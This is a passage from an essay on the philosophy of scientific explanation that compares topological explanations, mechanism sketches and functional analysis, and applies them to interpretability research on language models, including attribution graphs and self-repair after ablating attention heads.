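Brigandt and colleagues discuss a small pattern that can be explained this way, the feedforward loop. Gene X activates gene Z directly and also activates gene Y, which in turn activates Z. Suppose that Z needs both signals and that the route through Y takes ten minutes. Z stays off if X is active for only five minutes, but switches on after ten if X is active for 30. The loop therefore responds only to lasting signals, which can keep a cell from wasting energy on an enzyme for a nutrient that is about to disappear. The same explanation works for other genes, or for components that aren't genes, if they are connected in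 the same way.

But the graph alone does not explain this behaviour. Suppose that either signal is enough to activate Z. The three arrows stay the same, but now Z switches on as soon as X does, even for a five-minute signal. To explain the loop, we also have to know how Z combines its inputs. The graph explained more in the disease simulation because every person followed the same rule. Graphs generally explain less when the nodes respond to their inputs in different ways.

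Kostić and Khalifa (2022), in *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, agree that some topological explanations are mechanistic but deny that all of them are. They set out four requirements for a mechanistic one:

- The nodes stand for the parts or activities of a mechanism.
- The edges stand for interactions between them.
- The organisation of these parts and interactions is responsible for the behaviour.
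- The behaviour belongs to a higher level than the parts.

The roundworm's nervous system meets all four. The nodes are neurons, and the edges are connections through which they signal to one another. Information would spread less efficiently if the wiring were regular or random, and this efficiency is a property of the nervous system as a whole.

Their counterexample is a 2011 study of the macaque cortex by Yusuke Adachi and colleagues. Activity in some pairs of brain areas rises and falls together even though no nerve fibres run directly between them, only fibres that link each to a third area. To explain how much these pairs contribute to coordinated activity across the cortex, the researchers simulated thousands of random networks. Some matched the real cortex in how often connected groups of three areas occurred, while others matched it in clustering or other measures. The networks matched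 on groups of three accounted for the contribution far better than the others.

Kostić and Khalifa argue that this explanation fails the last two requirements. It uses a property of the whole cortex to explain something about its areas, so it explains a lower level by a higher one. They also argue that some groups of three have no causal connection to the pairs in question, yet the model implies that changing only those groups would still change the result. No mechanism could work like that, because a part has to affect a behaviour to be responsible for it.

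The argument about levels is easy to resist, since Kostić and Khalifa allow that one might see both quantities as properties of the whole cortex. The argument about causal connection would be stronger if someone had changed only the disconnected groups. In the simulations Kostić and Khalifa describe, the researchers varied the overall frequency instead. That frequency might predict the result well because most groups lie on routes that affect the pairs. The model's odd implication about the remaining groups would then be a flaw in a rough summary, not evidence of a non-mechanistic explanation.

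### Craver's objections

Carl Craver, who defends mechanistic explanation, argued in 2016 that many network models of the brain explain nothing. He objects partly to what the nodes and edges represent. Researchers often use electrode positions or small cubes of tissue as nodes, and draw an edge where activity at two nodes is correlated. Such nodes are convenient places to measure, not working parts, and the correlations may not reflect any interaction. Craver compares such a graph to a barometer, which predicts a storm but doesn't explain it.

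This is a problem for Kostić and Khalifa's general account of topological explanation. On that account, a system's topological property explains a behaviour if the system has both and the behaviour would have been different had the property been different. They test the account on a study of people with epilepsy by Robert Helling and colleagues. The average correlation between scalp electrodes fell in patients who responded well to drug treatment and rose in those who responded badly. The account would count the change in correlation as an explanation of the response, which is the kind of case Craver objects to.

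Kostić and Khalifa suggest accepting Craver's point and requiring that the nodes and edges stand for real parts and interactions. Adachi's study meets this requirement because its explanation relies on brain areas and the fibres between them, but the epilepsy study does not.

This concession limits what topological explanation can do for systems without modular parts, because researchers can leave open what each part contributes but still have to identify the parts. Rathkopf similarly thinks that network models work best when it is clear what the nodes are, and notes that this is often controversial in neuroscience. Topological explanation therefore suits a system with clear parts but no separate operations to assign to them, and offers little help when the boundaries between parts are disputed.

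Another objection concerns the direction of explanation. In the disease model, we can infer slow spread from a small number of shortcuts, and we can also infer the small number of shortcuts from slow spread, but the slow spread does not explain why there are few shortcuts. Craver argues that causal or similar relations must settle which inference explains. Kostić and Khalifa (2021), in *The Directionality of Topological Explanations*, reply that an account of explanation can get the direction right without requiring such relations. For the macaque study, they rely on background knowledge. It is easier to imagine intervening on brain areas and their connections than on correlations, which gives some reason to think that the anatomy explains the correlations unless further evidence shows otherwise. Kostić and Pincock (2026), in *Non-causal Explanations of Social and Biological Networks*, defend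 two ways to make sense of a network explanation under such restrictions, one broadly ontic, appealing to relations in the world, and the other pragmatic.

Interventions show that the number of shortcuts affects how fast an epidemic spreads, and not the reverse. Closing an airport removes shortcuts and slows the disease. Making the disease less infectious also slows it, but leaves the number of shortcuts unchanged. However, Woodward uses this same test to identify causes, so relying on it makes the pattern of contacts look like a cause. Ross (2020), in *Distinguishing topological and causal explanation*, likewise argues that the two kinds of explanation are harder to separate than many philosophers have assumed.

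Another problem is relevance, because a graph has many measurable properties and some will match a behaviour without making any difference to it. *On the role of erotetic constraints in noncausal explanations* approaches this problem through the question an explanation is supposed to answer. The question can narrow down what would count as an answer, but researchers still need evidence to choose between the remaining properties. Adachi and colleagues produced such evidence by varying the frequency of connected groups of three nodes while controlling for clustering and other measures.

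### Graphs of trained networks

The obvious graph of a neural network has its units as nodes and its connections as edges. In many networks, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Training then leaves the graph unchanged, and a network that identifies birds has the same graph as one of the same design that detects fraud, so the graph cannot explain why these networks behave differently. In a transformer, the running sum allows every component to affect every component in later layers, so the path length between components in different layers is always 1.

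A graph of a network's design can still explain some things the network cannot do. Attention heads in a language model carry information only forwards through the text, so no path leads from a later token to an earlier one. The numbers the model computes for the first word of a sentence therefore cannot depend on the second word, whatever the weights are. This is a topological explanation in Huneman's sense, but it applies equally to every model with this design.

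To explain what training has produced, researchers need a graph that training can change. One option is to draw an edge only where a weight is large, but such a graph can change even when the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose unit A feeds unit B with a weight of 0.5, B feeds unit C with a weight of 0.5, and we keep every edge with a weight above 0.3. The graph contains a path from A to C. Now we multiply all the weights into B by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10. If B follows the common rule of turning negative sums into zero, its output becomes ten times as large, and the smaller outgoing weights exactly cancel the increase, so the network gives the same answer to every input. But the weight from B to C is now 0.05, so the graph loses that edge and the path that ran through it.

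Researchers can avoid this by measuring influence, such as by ablating B and recording how much C changes. The measured influence then depends on the input. If B adds 2 to C's sum and another unit subtracts 5, C outputs zero with or without B. If the other unit is silent, removing B lowers C's output from 2 to zero. Averaging over many inputs would give a moderate influence that might not occur on any of them. A graph built from these averages would also include edges that are never active together, like the graphs with date hubs. Drawing edges from correlations would be worse, because two units can respond to the same words without affecting each other.

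The choice of nodes matters too. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so a graph of neurons may fail Craver's test for working parts. Researchers could use features or pieces of weight matrices as nodes instead, but the graph will then depend on the method they used to find them.

These choices affect what we can infer about damage from graph measures. If a few components have most of the strong connections, then by Huneman's reasoning the network should usually survive random ablations but suffer badly when it loses a hub. Researchers could test this by measuring the influence of components on one another, then using the graph to predict how the model performs when several are missing. They should not identify the hubs by how much damage their removal does, because that would make the prediction true almost by definition. As with the yeast knockouts, survival after random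 ablations would be weak evidence by itself, because the removed components might have been idle.

Gao and colleagues came close to an experiment on a network's graph when they trained weight-sparse transformers. Because they imposed the sparsity themselves, the small circuits in these models are better evidence that sparse connections lead to small circuits than a correlation between the two would be. However, training also gave the remaining weights different values, so the pattern of connections was not the only thing that changed.

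The result also concerns only the size of the circuits. Nobody could tell from the graph of the quotation-mark circuit what its task is. The circuit chooses the closing mark using a signal that distinguishes double marks from single ones. If someone reversed the sign of that signal at this step, the model would tend to choose the wrong mark, but the graph would stay the same.

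## Mechanism sketches: explanations with declared gaps

A graph of connections leaves out what each part does because the explanation is meant to work without that information. Researchers who think an explanation needs it, but don't yet have it, can describe the mechanism as far as they know it and mark what is missing. Philosophers call this a mechanism sketch. If accounts of entangled systems are only sketches, the difficulty may come from gaps in current knowledge rather than from the systems themselves.

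### Sketches, schemas and complete descriptions

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. A complete description would include every entity, activity and feature of the organisation that matters to the mechanism's behaviour, and nothing else.

A mechanism schema leaves out detail that people could supply. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is DNA → RNA → protein. For a particular gene, a biologist can fill in the DNA, RNA and protein sequences and explain how the cell carries out each step. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. Black boxes and question marks stand in for what is missing, as do words like "activate" and "inhibit", which can make a sketch look more finished than it is.

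The first account of the fruit fly's clock was a mechanism sketch because nobody yet knew how the protein PER slows the copying of its own gene. Researchers later filled this gap by discovering that PER acts through other proteins, and they kept the feedback loop in the explanation.

Philosophers also distinguish how-possibly models, which describe parts that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually models, which describe the parts that do. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf 2011) treats this as a matter of degree of evidence, so a model moves closer to being a how-actually model as support for it accumulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a matter of truth, so a how-possibly model that is correct is also a how-actually model, even if nobody knows it is correct.

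On either reading, a model can be detailed without being well supported. Goldbeter's detailed model of the fly's clock, for example, showed only how a clock could work. Conversely, anatomists can be confident that the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, has three main parts, even though that description leaves out the many types of cell in each.

### Whether psychological models are sketches

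Psychologists often explain an ability without mentioning the brain. In 1983 the philosopher Robert Cummins described one way of doing this, functional analysis, which divides an ability into simpler ones. For example, a child's ability to do long division can be explained by her ability to copy numbers, multiply and subtract, and to do these things in the right order. The analysis doesn't identify the part of the brain that multiplies.

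Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, and that adding the missing structure turns them into full mechanistic explanations. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs their reasoning as follows. An activity can't occur without something that takes part in it. Functional analysis describes the activities on which a behaviour depends, while mechanistic explanation describes both the activities and the things that take part in them. Both therefore describe the same kind of dependence, but functional analysis leaves more out.

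Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three claims in Piccinini and Craver's position: functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are the same kind of explanation, functional analysis is a form of mechanistic explanation, and functional analyses are unsatisfactory as they stand. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, since leaving out irrelevant detail is not a flaw. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver's reasons are about what functional analyses should be, while their premise is about what functional analyses are.

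The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro offers a counterexample from a 1969 experiment by Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, had to say whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether or not it had, which suggests that they checked the whole list every time. If they had checked the numbers in order and stopped at a match, a list of six would have taken six comparisons when the test number was absent but only 3.5 on average when it was present. Checking the whole list explains why they were no faster when the number was present, and naming the neurons involved would not improve the explanation.

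Rumana concedes that Piccinini and Craver's argument fails for questions like this one, which ask why one thing happened and not another. It also fails for explanations of general types of behaviour, because different brains may produce the same behaviour differently. Rumana defends it only for the full explanation of a single piece of behaviour, to which everything that made a difference is relevant, including the neurons.

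### Models whose components match no separate part

Weiskopf denies that good psychological models have to be sketches of mechanisms. One of his examples is JIM, a model of how people recognise objects. Its first layer represents the edges in a drawing, later layers combine them into simple solid shapes such as blocks and cones, and the last layer identifies the object. Like people, JIM recognises objects well when a picture is mirrored or resized, but less well when it is rotated. Weiskopf also cites ALCOVE, a model that sorts things into categories by comparing them with stored examples. Its "attentional gates" make some properties, such as colour or shape, count for more in the comparison.

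These models have components with causes and effects, but Weiskopf argues that the components need not match separate parts of the brain. A modeller may treat many things as one, as in Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's model of sentence comprehension, where a single quantity called activation represents a set of resources that includes neurotransmitter supply and metabolic support. A modeller may also define a component by its job, as with the attentional gates, although there may be no single place in the brain that does that job. JIM even includes connections that its makers know to be unrealistic, which carry signals at infinite speed to keep distant cells firing together.

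Weiskopf accepts that some psychological models may turn out to be sketches. But he thinks others would explain behaviour even if neuroscientists never found matching parts, because researchers can use them to work out what would happen under other conditions. For instance, they can change ALCOVE's attention weight for colour, or damage the model and see which errors result. Researchers would improve such a model by adding detail about further functions, not about neurons.

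In *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Povich argues that JIM, ALCOVE and the related model SUSTAIN are mechanism sketches after all. His evidence comes from a type of brain imaging in which researchers calculate how a quantity in a model should change from trial to trial, then look for brain activity that changes in the same way. A match is evidence that the quantity corresponds to something in the brain, but brain activity can track a quantity without computing it.

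Weiskopf discusses a proposal linking SUSTAIN's operations to brain regions, in which the hippocampus creates new groups of remembered examples and the prefrontal cortex directs their storage and retrieval. He points out that these regions also do many other things, and that the stored examples are probably spread over much of the cortex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows a mechanism's components to be spread out, but Weiskopf thinks this makes it hard to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins, the same problem Kohler faced when he enlarged the system that detects motion in the retina.

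A better test than location is whether researchers can change a component and get the effects the model predicts. The attentional gates do fairly well, because researchers can shift people's attention with rewards or disrupt it with distractions, and see the effects in how people categorise things and judge their similarity. JIM's infinitely fast connections cannot pass, because they don't exist. But distant brain regions do sometimes synchronise, so something else may do what these connections do in the model.

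### Incomplete sketches and false ones

According to Weiskopf, the scale from sketch to complete description mixes up leaving out parts that a system has with including parts that it lacks. Adding detail corrects only the first fault. For systems without modular parts, the danger is that a sketch will assign separate jobs to parts when the system does not divide the work that way.

Suppose a system receives two numbers, *p* and *q*, and reports both. The obvious sketch has one unit that carries *p* and another that carries *q*. But suppose the activities of its two units are really

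*h*₁ = *p* + *q* and *h*₂ = *p* − *q*

and it reports (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 and (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2. These reports are always right, so observing the system's behaviour would never reveal the mistake in the sketch. An ablation would. If *p* is 3 and *q* is 1, the units have activities of 4 and 2. Setting the first to zero changes the reports from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1. The sketch predicted that only one report would change.

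We can still correct the sketch by choosing different parts. Raising both activities by the same amount raises the report of *p* without changing the report of *q*, so a pattern across the two units carries *p*. If the system had instead memorised a separate pair of reports for each pair of inputs, nothing inside it would carry *p* whatever the value of *q*, and the sketch would be false however much detail we added.

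Experiments can help tell an incomplete sketch from a false one. If a proposed component is real, changing it should affect the components that depend on it and have little effect on the others. Researchers can also put the component into the state it would have for a different input, and the output should change to match. A good fit to ordinary behaviour is much weaker evidence, because a table of memorised outputs could fit just as well.

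Researchers can also fill a gap and see whether the rest of the explanation still works. The account of the fly's clock passed this test, but Barkai and Leibler's model of how bacteria swim towards food did less well. Matthiessen points out in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology* that the model left out some of the reactions that transfer phosphate groups between proteins. When other researchers added these reactions and kept the model's assumptions about the enzyme CheR, the model no longer produced exact adaptation, which revealed a problem that the omission had hidden.

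### Schemas of cell networks

Matthiessen regards mathematical models of cell networks as mechanism schemas that biologists are still constructing and testing. Researchers start from measurements of gene activity and use statistics to infer a graph of which genes affect which. Many graphs usually fit the data, so each is only a how-possibly model. The researchers rule out some using other knowledge, such as where proteins bind to DNA, and then test the rest by disturbing the cell.

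One method assumes that, near a steady state, small changes in the network approximately follow

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *u*

where *x* lists the changes in the amounts of RNA from different genes, *u* is a disturbance that the researchers impose, and *A* is a table of how strongly each gene affects each other gene. When the cell settles, *Ax* = −*u*. The researchers know *u* and can measure *x*, so enough different disturbances allow them to calculate *A*.

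In a hypothetical network of two genes, one unit of extra production of the first gene's RNA raises the amount of that RNA by 1 and lowers the amount of the second gene's RNA by 0.5. The same disturbance to the second gene raises its own RNA by 1 and leaves the first gene's unchanged. The calculation then gives an effect of −0.5 from the first gene on the second and no effect in the other direction. It works only if the disturbances leave *A* unchanged, and Greenspan's imaginary network lacks this modularity.

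Matthiessen argues against Pierre-Alain Braillard, who thinks abstract design principles can explain some features of cells without mechanistic detail. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that a particular kind of feedback makes Barkai and Leibler's model adapt exactly, and argued that any system needs such feedback to adapt this robustly. Matthiessen replies that a thermostat can have the same feedback, so the principle alone can't explain how a bacterium works. He thinks the principle's real use is to narrow down the possible mechanisms.

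His reply is convincing for questions about a particular species. *Bacillus subtilis* has three systems for adapting to its surroundings where *E. coli* needs only one, and the shared principle does not explain why. But the feedback these different systems share does seem to explain why they all return to the same level of activity.

Eric Hochstein, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks that a single model rarely contains a whole explanation. Most explanations need several models, which simplify in different ways and so contradict one another if all are taken literally. For example, JIM's infinitely fast connections contradict any realistic model of nerve signals, but the two could still help to explain the same ability. On this view, researchers need not fill a gap in a sketch if another model covers it. They do need to know which claims in each model are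 simplifications, because otherwise they could dismiss any conflicting evidence as contradicting only a simplification.

### An attribution graph for one answer

Researchers at Anthropic have drawn mechanism diagrams with marked gaps for a language model. Each diagram, called an attribution graph, traces how the model arrived at one output for one input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024.

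In one example, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers trained a substitute to imitate the model using parts that are easier to interpret than neurons. It keeps the attention heads but replaces the blocks of neurons with 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are typically active for any one token. As in a sparse dictionary, many features respond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block.

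For a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues found that their best substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add error terms to the substitute, which make up for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention between tokens at its values in the original model. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original's output, but because the correction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

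The researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one:

contribution of *s* to *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. The sum of the contributions to a feature determines whether it becomes active and how strongly. Error terms also contribute to this sum, but the graph has no connections leading into them, so anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop at them.

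Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The researchers remove the less important nodes and connections, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group features with related meanings by hand. In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both routes lead to "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

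### Testing the graph

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became weaker, but those for naming a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for naming a capital but hardly changed those for Texas. They also replaced the features for Texas with features for California, which they had found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the new state's capital.

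Some of the experiments are weaker tests than they appear. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the layers up to a chosen point at the values they have set, so the effects in those layers are bound to agree with the direct effects in the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also chose the feature groups and labels before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

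Ameisen and colleagues checked the method more broadly by comparing how strongly one feature influences another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs identically. When they made the same changes in the corrected substitute and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore needs more checking than a single step.

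### Whether the graph is a mechanism sketch

An attribution graph fits the philosophers' description of a sketch well, because it proposes parts and interactions and its error terms are black boxes. Holding attention fixed leaves another acknowledged gap, since the graph traces what information the heads moved between tokens but not why they moved it. Unlike most sketches, a graph explains a single output, and Rumana defends Piccinini and Craver's argument as applied to this kind of explanation. The Dallas and Oakland graphs also share a schema, city → state → capital, which a researcher can fill in with different places.

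Strictly speaking, the graph describes the substitute, so it's only a how-possibly model of Claude 3.5 Haiku until experiments on Haiku itself support it. The California experiment provides good support for the two-step route, but none for the many smaller connections in the graph that nobody tested.

The error terms also cannot reveal every mistake, because they record only where the features fail to reproduce the original's activity, and the substitute can reproduce that activity through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia and the model has to name the country that goes with Copenhagen. When they used a separate set of features for each layer, the graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers. This strengthening disappeared from the graph when they used their usual method,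 in which a feature can write to many layers at once. If it does occur in the original model, the simpler graph misdescribes the mechanism, even though nothing in it marks a gap.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate reflects how often they found the method useful, not how often the graphs were correct. They published examples where the method had worked, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For the other prompts, the features may be wrong or the important step may lie in the attention heads, but it is also possible that no separable parts are involved, so we can't assume that those graphs are merely incomplete.

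Later work has begun to address these gaps. Ameisen and colleagues suggested explaining the attention patterns with an approach from an older mathematical framework for transformers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) revisited that framework in terms of features, but presented its ideas as preliminary. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model's weights, including those in the attention layers, which the graphs leave unexplained, but they did this only for a small model.

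## Whether compensation shows that a network has no parts

When researchers ablate a component of a language model, the model often does nearly as well, because later components change what they contribute. Each side of the dispute can claim this self-repair as support. It resembles Dupré's account of the spindle, where no pathway has a job of its own, so it seems to favour the view that mechanistic explanation works only for systems with separable parts. But someone who is still looking for the right parts can reply that researchers have described the parts badly. A defender of dynamic mechanistic explanation would expect each part's contribution to depend on the others. To choose between these readings, we need to know what the later components do when they compensate.

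### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The first detailed case came from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied how it continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers measured performance by subtracting the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher score 99.3% of the time.

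The circuit diagram contains 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, and others use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three "name movers" then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence, which raises its score. Two "negative name movers" lower the score of the name they find.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about three unrelated people, which removes the information about whom to name. The difference in score fell by only 5%, although the name movers carry out the last step and removing them should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads were now raising the score of the right name, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names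 equally, and two had favoured the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Such a network does better in training if it can still work when any one unit is missing. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2 Small.

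### Larger models and ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues studied a Chinchilla-family model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with the output it produced on other prompts.

The researchers measured a layer's importance in two ways: by how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, and by how far that score falls when the layer is ablated. The fall should be at least as large as the layer's own contribution, because ablation also removes input that later layers may use. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 added more to the score than before, while the contributions of heads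 in other layers hardly changed.

Some later blocks of units, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also responded to an ablation by lowering it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named the response of the attention layers after the Hydra, a mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

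Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single heads rather than whole layers, and ordinary text rather than selected prompts, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They ablated heads in the billion-weight model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar experiments on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average, and the amount for a single head varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model's score for the correct token even rose after the ablation.

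Part of the effect, possibly 30%, came from the way these models rescale their final sum. Another part came from neurons that normally work against the ablated head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. A few such neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. In one experiment, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation or to follow simple rules.

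Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small copy names in some ordinary text, with nothing ablated, and even on Wang and colleagues' task when given the input that the name movers normally get. One possible explanation is that all these heads can copy a name in the right context, and that the earliest ones usually do so first and produce a signal that the name has been copied. On that account, "backup" describes a head's position in the order more than a special function. But Rushing and Nanda also had evidence against extending this explanation to every head, since some heads with basic functions, such as passing on the identity of the previous token, did not seem to have others that could replace them.

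### An example with two parts

Compensation can mislead. Suppose part A adds 3 to a network's output, and part B adds 1 when A is active and 3 when A is silent.

| Removed | A adds | B adds | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing either part alone lowers the output by 1, so the two single ablations together account for only half of the output. They also make A and B look equally important, although A supplies three quarters of the output in the intact network. If we remove A while holding B at its usual 1, the output falls by 3, which is A's share. Both measurements of A are correct, but removing A alone measures how much worse the network does without it, while removing A with B held fixed measures how much A normally adds.

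A circuit diagram can be wrong in the same way. If our diagram contained only A, it would produce 3 of the 4 and seem fairly accurate. Wang and colleagues tested for such omissions by removing the same heads from the diagram and from the whole model, then checking whether both performed equally badly. In our example, removing A leaves the diagram with an output of 0 and the whole network with 3, so the diagram is missing something.

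Their diagram, which includes the backup heads, produced 87% of the model's difference in score. The 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, so the researchers could test only a sample. Removing random sets or whole groups of similar heads revealed little. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the diagram and the model as much as 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the model's original difference of 3.56. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

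Even with a complete set of ablations, we might not know what B does. Suppose B also depends on an input, *c*, which was 1 in the table. B adds *c* while A is active, but once A is silent, B might add either *c* + 2 or 3*c*. Both rules give 3 when *c* is 1, so both fit every number in the table. When *c* is 2, the intact output is 5, and removing A lowers it to 4 under the first rule but raises it to 6 under the second. This rise would look like the overcompensation that Rushing and Nanda saw on some tokens.

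It is tempting to say that losing A changes the way B works. But we can write either possibility as a single rule. If *a* is 1 when A is active and 0 when it is silent, B adds

*c* + 2(1 − *a*) or *c*(3 − 2*a*)

Removing A changes the value of *a* but not the formula. The formula seems to change only if we forget that A is one of B's causes. We would then write that B adds *c* before the ablation and something else after it, and might conclude that the ablation had altered B. McGrath and colleagues describe self-repair with a toy model of the same type, in which a later component makes up the missing amount when an earlier one departs from its normal value, and otherwise adds nothing.

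This matters for Woodward's condition, which requires that the rule for one part stay the same when the rules for others change. A description of the network is modular if it lists A among B's causes but not if it leaves A out, even though the network is the same in both cases.

### Turning a component down gradually

An ordinary ablation tests only one alternative to a component's normal activity, so it cannot distinguish a part that switches on when a signal disappears from one that responds in proportion to the signal. If we turned A down by half in the example with *c* = 1, a proportional B would add 2, while a B that responds only when A is completely silent would still add 1.

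Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of experiment on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved the activity of these neurons step by step from its value for one statement to its value for the other, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict at every step. They describe the results with a straight line:

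contribution = *b* + *γλ*

Here *λ* is 1 when the main neurons have their normal activity, −1 when they have the activity for the opposite statement, and 0 when they are halfway between. The slope *γ* measures how strongly the later component responds, and *b* is that component's contribution when *λ* is 0.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those. For true statements, one neuron in the model Qwen2.5-7B had a *b* of −1.78 and a *γ* of −1.16, so it contributed about −2.94 normally and −1.78 at the halfway point. Its contribution counted against the verdict throughout, and became smaller as the signal weakened, but an ablation study might have recorded this rise of 1.16 as repair.

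To test the lines, Ahmad and colleagues fitted them at three values of *λ* and used them to predict the contributions at two others. The predictions accounted for between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. The two new values lay between the original ones, where slightly curved lines fitted better, and the response levelled off outside that range. The argument about modularity requires only that one rule, straight or curved, cover both the intact and the disturbed network.

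Ahmad and colleagues think they have found the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda considered unlikely. That goes further than their evidence, which comes mainly from one task and from components they selected for having weights that favoured words such as "true" and "lie". They did repeat the experiment on a circuit chosen by other researchers, Wang and colleagues. They weakened two of the three name movers and examined ten heads in later layers. The contributions of seven heads followed a line, increasing as the signal weakened.

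One of the seven heads was the third name mover, so a head can be a name mover in the diagram and still respond like a backup. The strongest response came from a negative name mover, whose slope was more than twice the sum of the other six. Much of what looks like repair in this circuit is therefore an opposing head weakening. This is closer to distributed robustness than to redundancy, because no spare part has to take over.

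The other negative name mover at first seemed to break the rule, because its contribution fell and then rose again as the researchers turned down the name movers. It received the name movers' signal largely through the first negative name mover, which was also changing during the experiment. When the researchers controlled that first head together with the two name movers, the irregularity disappeared, and a straight line explained 97% of the variation, up from 41%. The other head had looked erratic because the researchers had left out one of its causes, just as B looks erratic when we leave out A.

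### What fixed weights can show

A more general argument, which doesn't depend on any particular experiment, is that an ablation leaves the other weights unchanged, so a unit-by-unit description of the network stays modular however much self-repair occurs. If a description in terms of larger parts stops working after an ablation, the problem is how it groups the units or which causes it includes.

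Ahmad and colleagues found some direct support for this in the weights. They compared the direction in which the main neurons write to the residual stream with the directions that later components read. The better the match, the more strongly a component tended to respond, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. So before ablating anything, one can partly predict which components will respond. But the match does not predict whether a component will oppose the signal or pass it on, and it predicts the size of a component's normal contribution about equally well.

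Organisms are different because damage can change the rules. An injured brain can form new connections, and the knockout in Greenspan's imaginary gene network creates new links. In the example with A and B, an organism that lost A might gradually change until B added 3 whether or not A was active. We could detect this by restoring A. In a trained network, B would immediately return to 1 and the output to 4. In the organism, B would stay at 3 and the output would be 6. Biologists can try this test when they can silence a part temporarily, but after a permanent knockout they have to guess which kind of compensation they are seeing. Neural networks lose their advantage if someone trains them further after the ablation, since training changes the weights.

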